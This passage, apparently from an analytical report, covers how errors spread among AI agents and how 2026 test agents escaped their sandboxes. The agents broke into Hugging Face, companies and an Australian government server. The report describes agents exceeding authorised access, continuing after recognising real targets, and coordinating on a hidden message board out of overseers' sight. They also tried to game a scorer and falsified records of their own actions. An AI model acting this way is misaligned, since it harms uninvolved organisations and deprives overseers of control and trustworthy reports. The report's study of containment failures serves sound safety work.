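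In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the error. Some of these teams included an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread. How fast the error spread depended on how the team was organised. In a chain, it moved from one agent to the next. Where one agent coordinated the rest, the error reached all of them as soon as the coordinator accepted it. Where every agent could read every message, nearly all of them had picked up the error within three messages.

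How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, a false notice given to the coordinator reached 100% of the agents, while the same notice given to an ordinary worker reached only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. A deployer who can't check every agent should therefore probably check the coordinator first.

The researchers had put the notice in the first agent's own instructions, which gave that agent little reason to doubt it. An agent's ordinary mistake would carry less authority, so these figures are probably near the upper end of what to expect.

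Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, got a much more reassuring result. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one, from 0 (well supported) to 1. In chains of three, the average score improved from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

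Of the individual claims followed from one agent to the next, 35.2% were errors that the next agent corrected and 19.4% were errors that it weakened. Errors survived unchanged in 21.3% of cases and grew worse in 7.3%. Agents also sometimes deleted or "corrected" true claims, which lowered factual accuracy slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models rather than from teamwork. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, so in the main runs GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and LLaMA-3-70B, which had the best score, always went third. When the researchers changed the order in a separate test, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, which is worse than 0.272 but better than a single agent's 0.417. Some of the correction therefore seems to be real.

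The results most likely differ because the agents could check some claims but not others. Any large model has been trained on text about photosynthesis, so the second agent in a chain can recognise a false claim about it. The agent can't check an internal notice about where a particular company keeps its data in the same way, because its training data didn't include that information.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment in which teams of six agents shared a memory. The scenarios were fictional, so no model could know the facts from training. A separate agent then answered questions using only that memory. When the memory held one false statement and nothing to contradict it, the agent repeated the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The agent could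 decline to answer, and did so in all 1,551 cases where the team had stored nothing.

When a true statement appeared alongside the false one, the share of answers that gave only the false version fell sharply to 15%, although many more answers gave both. The models also differed much more in this case. The false version appeared in 60% of answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and in 16% of those from Claude Opus 5. The share of answers that gave only a false version rose to 42% when three or more false statements appeared beside one true one.

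Most facts that matter inside an organisation, such as which refund rule applies or which database is live, are more like the invented facts than like photosynthesis, so the pessimistic experiments are the better guide for agents doing a company's internal work.

### Why a second agent may miss the error

Companies often ask for a second opinion before an important decision, and another agent is a natural choice to provide it. Shen and colleagues tested this with three agents that shared one memory, which held a revoked rule and its replacement. In one scenario, the old rule let a software release go ahead with a single reviewer, and the new rule prohibited that. An executor decided what to do and recorded its decision, a reviewer was asked separately what the rules required, and a planner looked ahead to the next request. The reviewer never saw the executor's proposal, so it could not simply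 approve it.

The executor chose the forbidden action in 354 of 810 runs, or 43.7%. In 341 of those 354 runs, the reviewer independently chose it too.

The reviewer agreed with the executor's unsafe choices mostly because they shared a memory, not because the executor misled it. When the executor recorded nothing, the reviewer still agreed 81.7% of the time, since both agents had searched the same memory and found the same revoked rule. The executor's written record raised agreement to 96.3%. A reviewer that reads from the same source as the agent it reviews tends to repeat that agent's mistakes, however carefully the designers separate their roles.

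Counting sources has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a claim into shared memory only if two independent sources supported it. The rule caught word-for-word copies, but when the second source was a paraphrase of the same false claim, it accepted the claim 72% of the time. Agents paraphrase constantly, so a single error can easily appear to have independent support.

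In both cases, the remedy is to give the reviewer different information. At PocketOS, a reviewing agent that saw only the first agent's plan might well have agreed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. A reviewer that looked up the volume with the hosting company might have noticed that it held production data.

### What reduced the spread

Telling agents to ignore outdated facts helped only a little. In single-agent tests by Shen and colleagues, the share of unsafe decisions fell from 43.1% to 37.2% when this instruction was added. The agents couldn't follow it properly because nothing in the text showed which fact was outdated.

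Removing revoked notes before the agent could read them cut unsafe decisions to zero in both the single-agent and three-agent tests. Like a delay on deletions, this is an enforced limit, and it requires few resources. But it has to cover every agent that reads the memory. If a company filters what the executor reads but not what the reviewer reads, the reviewer still finds the revoked notes.

The filter also misses records of decisions that an agent made under a bad rule, because each record is a new note that nobody has revoked. When the researchers stored such decisions directly, the next agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs even with the filter on. When they let the memory software select what to keep, it discarded most of the records, and the figure was 7.5%. After correcting a false note, a company should therefore also look for whatever its agents wrote while relying on it.

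Another option is to restrict what enters the memory. The best practical rule that Li and colleagues tried admitted a claim only if it came from a type of source marked as authoritative, such as an official register. The agent that relied on the memory then gave false answers in 6% to 9% of cases, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that let it answer reasonably often. However, the rule also kept out more than half of the true claims. And because it relied entirely on the label, it would admit an outdated official policy page. When a false claim carried the authoritative label, the agent repeated it 70% of the time.

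Xie and colleagues instead checked the messages between agents. Their software splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictory claims back to the agent to rewrite, and it can look up claims that it can neither confirm nor reject. In tests with planted falsehoods, the final result stayed free of the false claim in 89% of runs with the fastest setting and 94% with the strictest. It did so in 32% of runs when agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them.

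The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) per successful task, compared with 21,000 for the fastest setting and 13,000 for self-review. It also took more than three and a half minutes per task, compared with one and a half for self-review. Most companies would find the added expense and time hard to justify for five extra percentage points on routine work, though perhaps not on payments.

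Blocking was essential. When the checks ran but did not block bad messages, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, barely more than the 2.2% with no protection. A company that logs suspicious messages for someone to read later should expect this to do little to stop false claims from spreading.

### Customers and invented policies

A colleague who doubts an agent's answer can check it against internal documents. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that customers usually lack that access, and that an invented policy from the company's own support channel looks just like a real one.

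The best-known dispute of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot in November 2022, after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow claims after the trip.

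Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that "the chatbot is a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page that the chatbot had linked to. Meta similarly argued that the engineer should have made other checks. It is reasonable to expect this of an engineer who is about to change who can see user data. Rivers did not accept that a customer should have to check, because the customer had no reason to think that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

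The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees. The sum was trivial for an airline, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The case became famous mainly because of the airline's argument. The chatbot was probably an older and simpler kind, since the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT came out, though people often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing facts. The customer's position would have been the same with either kind of chatbot.

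Air Canada's chatbot promised too much, whereas Cursor's support agent, "Sam", described a restriction that did not exist. In April 2025, some Cursor users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When a user emailed support, Sam replied that this was expected behaviour under a policy of one device per subscription. Many programmers work on several machines, so users began complaining and cancelling once the reply appeared on Reddit.

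Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied publicly that users could work on several machines and that the answer had come from an AI support bot. The company traced the logouts to a fault that appeared after it changed how it secured login sessions. It apologised, refunded the user, and began labelling AI-written replies from its support address.

A company is more likely to find out about a false promise of money than a false restriction, because a customer may claim the money but may just leave over the restriction. Cursor's users complained in public, which gave the company more chance to correct the answer than a quieter group of customers would have. The invented policy also hid the real fault, because users who believed the logouts were deliberate had no reason to report them as a bug.

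A support agent may handle every conversation on a subject, so even a rare error can affect many customers. Suppose it answers 1,000 refund questions a week and invents a rule in 2% of them. Twenty customers a week would then have a written promise the company never meant to make. If each promise cost the company C$650, the total would be C$13,000 a week. The other 980 answers would be correct, so a manager who read a few conversations would probably see nothing wrong.

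Cursor's labels are honest and help customers know when to be sceptical. But Meta's forum post was also labelled, and a customer has fewer ways to check an answer than Meta's engineer had. A company can do more by having the agent quote approved policy text and pass the question to a person when no text fits. It also has to remove withdrawn policies from what the agent can search, or the agent may quote a rule that no longer applies.

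## Spread into other organisations: the AI laboratories' test agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The victims had not bought the agents or agreed to take part in a test, and some had not noticed the intrusion.

All these agents were under evaluation, with some of their usual safeguards deliberately turned off. A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can attack computers, so that the developer knows what protection the model needs before release. The filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking would also block the test.

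The incidents involved some very capable models with a hacking task, plenty of time and few restraints, so they do not show how often an agent at an ordinary company would attack an unrelated organisation. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes preliminary experiments in which models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents.

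Both companies were testing their own products, however. The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tasks. Anthropic simulated ordinary programming and data work that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its test environment. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

### How an agent reaches a stranger

An agent may conclude that another organisation holds something useful for its task, as happened with Hugging Face, or mistake a real company for a fictional one in its instructions. It may also publish something harmful that an unrelated company then downloads.

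When an agent harms another organisation, that organisation and the one running the agent may not know of each other's involvement. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it, and during that time OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, Jer Crane could ask the agent that deleted the database what it had done.

### The warnings at OpenAI

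Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. Agents running an internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained that model to be highly persistent and never planned to release it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

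Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes all got software packages from the same internal service, which was connected to the internet. Like the storage volume at PocketOS, this service linked things that people thought were separate.

The first problems appeared in May, while OpenAI was training new models. Agents began using the package service as a message board to leave notes for one another. Some agents also reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both in late May.

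On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but the responders apparently did not discover this until July.

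OpenAI's report gives the advice without explaining why. A plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to look like an attack. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that builds such tests, says that most monitoring tools flag a test's legitimate activity too. Once the responders had traced the alert to a test, they may have thought that explained it, but they still needed to ask whether the test allowed what the agents were doing.

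The activity went on for another week, until it overloaded the package service late on 4 July and caused an outage. The next day, responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

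The repair was quick and sensible for a software flaw. But because the responders had treated the problem as one, the same model went back to the same kind of tasks, still without the usual safeguards. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board, the most visible sign that the agents were cooperating.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. The team in May and the responders on 27 June had both seen agents using the board, but this information did not reach the leaders in a form they could act on. OpenAI was still reviewing how this happened when it published its account, but it conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

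The decision to resume the tests was probably the easiest point at which to prevent the intrusion. Preventing it on 27 June would have meant interrupting a running test on limited evidence. By 7 July the tests had already stopped, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its own services, and a longer pause would mainly have delayed some results.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

The agents got past their isolation again within about a day of the restart. They set up a new message board on 8 July and began looking for help with their tasks on outside websites. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

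The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored files in someone's account on another, unnamed service. Neither user had any connection with the test.

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

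Nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The agents' written reasoning contained evidence of the attack. One agent described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

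A person reading these passages could have stopped the run. OpenAI monitored such reasoning mainly where its own staff used agents for coding, and much less in research tests. It estimates that the monitor it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Hugging Face was the only organisation that detected the attack on its systems and acted against it. Its alert system, which uses a language model to sort serious signals from routine ones, picked up the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but they could not switch off the agents, which continued to run at OpenAI. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

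According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. OpenAI had removed safeguards of this kind for the test. Hugging Face's staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines.

The logs contained about 17,600 actions. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed, and quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that every destructive cloud command was set to simulate the action rather than perform it. The agents seem to have been careful not to break things, which may have limited the damage but may also have made the intrusion harder to notice than an outage.

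### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible but did not know which model was involved or whose it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

Meanwhile, agents were gaining access to OpenAI's internal research systems. On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts. Within three hours, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs but did not yet suspect any link with Hugging Face.

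They found the link on 20 July. The files that the agents had stored in the outside account included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after the attack. Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address and the same outside account in its own investigation. The connection became clear when the two companies compared their evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

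The attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the first alert. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have heard about the intrusion there from Hugging Face, or found out much later. A company whose monitoring mainly protects its own systems can easily miss the harm its agents do elsewhere.

OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. It blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work that used the research model's family, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that it had overlooked. A research model can exist in many saved versions and be used in many experiments, so shutting it down may require searching for all of them.

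This account of who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but the METR and Redwood researchers did not examine OpenAI's response. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information from their report. Their review is good evidence of how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, but it cannot confirm why staff let the test continue on 27 June or restarted it on 7 July.

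### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

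All three occurred in tests built by Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection. Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans to agree each test's setup more clearly with customers. OpenAI's staff received alerts and misjudged them, whereas nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had checked the connection or watched the runs closely enough to get an alert.

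In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked in a test to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but had missed this one. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but this did not make it stop.

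The second incident harmed an uninvolved company. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package in about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code sent Claude some of the company's credentials, and Claude used them to enter the company's database.

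This company had no part in the fictional scenario, and Claude did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package, so even a complete list of the agent's intended targets would not have included it. The company was harmed because it was checking new software on everyone else's behalf.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

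The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had detected anything. In August, it found a fourth incident in records its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

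A lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent has done no harm. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because it had good detection and the attack was enormous. According to Irregular, the company in the first Anthropic incident had a poorly protected website. Organisations like that are the easiest to break into and the least likely to notice a break-in.

### Meta, and a supplier in common

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a test. Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Reportedly, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it also made changes inside the company's systems. Two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about Meta's containment and detection,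 and about how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

Irregular says this was the same underlying problem that Anthropic had reported. ComplexDiscovery says Irregular also ran the test environment in a separate incident with OpenAI models, reported on 4 August. That incident was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

In the scenario with the matching name, models from several of Irregular's customers targeted the real website. One supplier's mistake apparently exposed the same little-known site to models from competing laboratories. Lovable's faulty access check spread similarly, except that in Irregular's case the copies ran at different companies. None of the laboratories could have spotted the pattern from its own records alone.

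### Bad behaviour, weak containment or a faulty test?

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's values. Claude had been told to break in and wrongly told that it was offline. Such tests often use realistic-looking targets, so a target's appearance did not prove that it was real. Irregular goes further and argues that the website incident is weak evidence about any particular model, since most leading models could have broken into a site with such weak security.

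Irregular's argument is about ability, so it does not explain why Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Willison (2026) relays a report of three similar break-ins by Google's models, which Google says stopped each time they found that the company was real.

Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation in September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI incident, with the evidence edited. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model single results from the incident, without the preceding work. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system.

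Anthropic now says that its models showed "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they pursued a narrow task recklessly. It also admits that it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The concession is significant because the first interpretation was more flattering to Anthropic's product.

Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often in reruns with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model decided to stop its attack, but it continued in most reruns, so the real outcome may have been luck rather than good judgement.

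In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The software running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use. But all three models faced the same kind of scenario, so the scenario is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Anthropic thinks part of the explanation is that it left some exercises out of Mythos 5's training, which it now calls a mistake. The omitted exercises included ones that reward a model for accepting failure.

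Other commentators emphasise containment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem was the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic agrees that sealed environments would have prevented its incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

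SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws similar lessons from the Hugging Face attack. It recommends familiar measures, such as isolating whatever runs code and limiting what each credential permits, and describes the agents' speed and autonomy as the main novelty. The advice is good but fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Claude used access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a barrier the company had built. A company can check for open access much more easily than it can prove that a barrier has no flaws.

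The OpenAI test was also faulty because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic's models also looked elsewhere when they could not reach their targets. As in *Agent Meltdowns*, obstacles prompted unsafe behaviour, but these agents were far more capable and had much more time.

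Accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI initially said the same. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject flags obtained by cheating. But OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

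Both accounts describe cheating, but the second makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. The agents were trying to hide how they got their answers, and some also tampered with records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Even so, an investigator should not rely only on a record that the agent can edit.

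OpenAI accepts that its models misbehaved. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tools in unintended ways, and that this behaviour had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. But its technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario", produced by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly it set the limits. Clearer limits would probably have helped, but they might not have been enough, since many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

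Better isolation would have kept the agents away from other organisations. Once they were out, the damage depended largely on whether they stopped on their own, and none of the laboratories could rely on them to do so.

Most deployed agents need the internet for their work, so their deployers cannot seal them off from it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test closer to that situation. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and reported on 4 August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on live systems.

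## Spread through publicity and late notification

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its older test records for similar cases. In August 2026 it found that one of its agents had got into an Australian government server in June while looking up statistics. The agent did not see any individual's medical records, but the incident led to a government investigation, a public apology and a parliamentary hearing. Much of the anger was about what OpenAI did after it found out.

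The response to an error can add to its harm. Whoever learns of the error first may wait before telling the affected organisation, which cannot protect itself in the meantime. The warning may also go to someone with no authority to act on it. If the public hears the story from an angry victim or a politician, the organisation responsible has little say in how people understand it. Reporters and legislators also start looking for other cases.

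### What the agent did

OpenAI gives its models research questions like those users might ask. In this case, the question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was experimental, intended for internal use, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

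The agent had trouble finding the spending figures. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, and the agency Services Australia runs the statistics site. The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It then read internal files and wrote some of its own, still looking for the figures.

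Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had a hacking task, this one was working on a question that a student or journalist might have asked.

### Who learned, and when

The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct how the warning was passed on. Two of the dates below come from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed by HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The break-in happened on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia.

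| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics server, and nobody notices |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
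| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

The email came 83 days after the break-in, whether both dates are American or both Australian. News reports usually say 84 because they mix the two. The delay combines two different failures. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn what its agent had done, then at least 29 more to tell the agency.

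Altman met Marles during those 29 days. Bot Mutiny reports Marles as saying that Altman did not mention the break-in. Either OpenAI had again failed to pass a warning up to its leaders, as it had with the agents' message board in July, or Altman knew about the break-in and missed an easy chance to tell the government.

The government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Services Australia didn't ask for details until 11 days after reading the email. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email arrived.

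The wording of the email may have contributed. OpenAI wrote that it was reporting "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". An agency gets many tips about vulnerabilities, and the sensible first step is to check that the flaw exists, which Services Australia's staff did. Their security chief told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". If OpenAI had begun by writing that its agent broke into the server in June, the staff might have called someone more senior that afternoon.

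### OpenAI's reason for waiting

OpenAI at first attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 28 September it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it said it had wanted to give the government a full account but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

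This reason has some merit, because a company that sent a warning for every suspicious log entry would raise many false alarms. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, and an agent's visit to a website is not always an intrusion. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed, and what they downloaded seems to have been public. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the data should have been accessible.

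But waiting did not produce a full account. The email had five paragraphs, and one of its reassurances was wrong. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its apology less than three weeks later it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia urgently needed to know this, because a stolen credential can be used until someone replaces it.

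The wait also left the flaw open. OpenAI knew by 12 August that an outsider could run instructions on a government server without a password, but the agency did not know and so could not fix the flaw. Even if no attacker found it in the next four weeks, the server was at risk throughout.

OpenAI had acted faster in July, when it reported the flaw in its package service to JFrog one day after discovering the break-in. Anthropic notified the organisations in its own three incidents four days after it began searching. OpenAI's search was larger, since it eventually notified more than 100 organisations, but it did not have to finish searching before warning one of them.

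The need to establish the facts is therefore a good reason to delay a full report, but not to delay a first warning. To warn Services Australia, OpenAI needed to know which server the agent had entered and roughly when and how. It could have sent the rest later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing on 6 October that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age.

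Albanese gave a similar reason for his own timing. When a journalist asked whether he had held back the news until he could speak to Altman, or because it suited his campaign for AI rules at the United Nations, he answered that "this was about ascertaining the facts" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). But he went public about five days after his office heard, while the forensic investigation was continuing, and said the findings were provisional. OpenAI could also have disclosed provisional findings in August, at least in private.

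### How people told the story

Albanese described the portal as a public site with non-sensitive statistics and said there was no evidence that the incident had affected any individual. But the word "Medicare" suggested something worse, and the first journalist to speak asked how many of the country's 27 million people the incident had affected.

Several outlets also made the breach sound more serious than the evidence supported. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it the latest in a "long list of hacks in Australia", including breaches at the telecoms company Optus, which affected 9.5 million customers, and the prescription service MediSecure, which exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. Smalley and Greig wrote that the portal contained "private information", which conflicts with Albanese's account. TechRadar's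 *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* correctly reported that the agent saw no patient records, but ended by referring to hacked "national medical databases".

OpenAI erred in the other direction when it wrote that the model had "discovered a way to gain non-public access". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, wrote that the agent broke in and stole files. "Broke in" more plainly describes running commands on someone else's server without permission. "Stole" may suggest a motive the agent didn't have, since it was still trying to answer a question about skin medicines.

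The five-paragraph email became a story in itself, largely because OpenAI had signed it "Best". The choice of inbox was a much bigger mistake than the harmless sign-off, but it was harder to explain in a headline. At the hearing, the opposition MP Aaron Violi asked whether AI had helped to write the email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. According to HotNews.ro, the Guardian then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, although people reviewed and sent it. This led to another round of press stories.

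The break-in would have made the news even with prompt notification. It may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) points out that Medicare is a trusted national institution and that Australians were already wary of AI. In an August survey, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity.

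Some of the disruption to OpenAI's work came from its response to the agent's behaviour rather than from the delay. OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models. But the complaints that Albanese put to Altman were about the late notice and the use of a public mailbox, both of which OpenAI could have avoided with a phone call in August. Kwon's apology to parliament was largely about the same failings.

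### What the attention uncovered

The list of incidents grew quickly once the Medicare case was public. OpenAI named all four affected Australian bodies in its apology. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI had notified Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day Albanese spoke. OpenAI had considered the institute's case too minor to meet its criterion for disclosure. It later added a fifth case, in which a model researching wildfires had sent specially written queries to a New South Wales parks service to infer details of its database that were not meant to be public.

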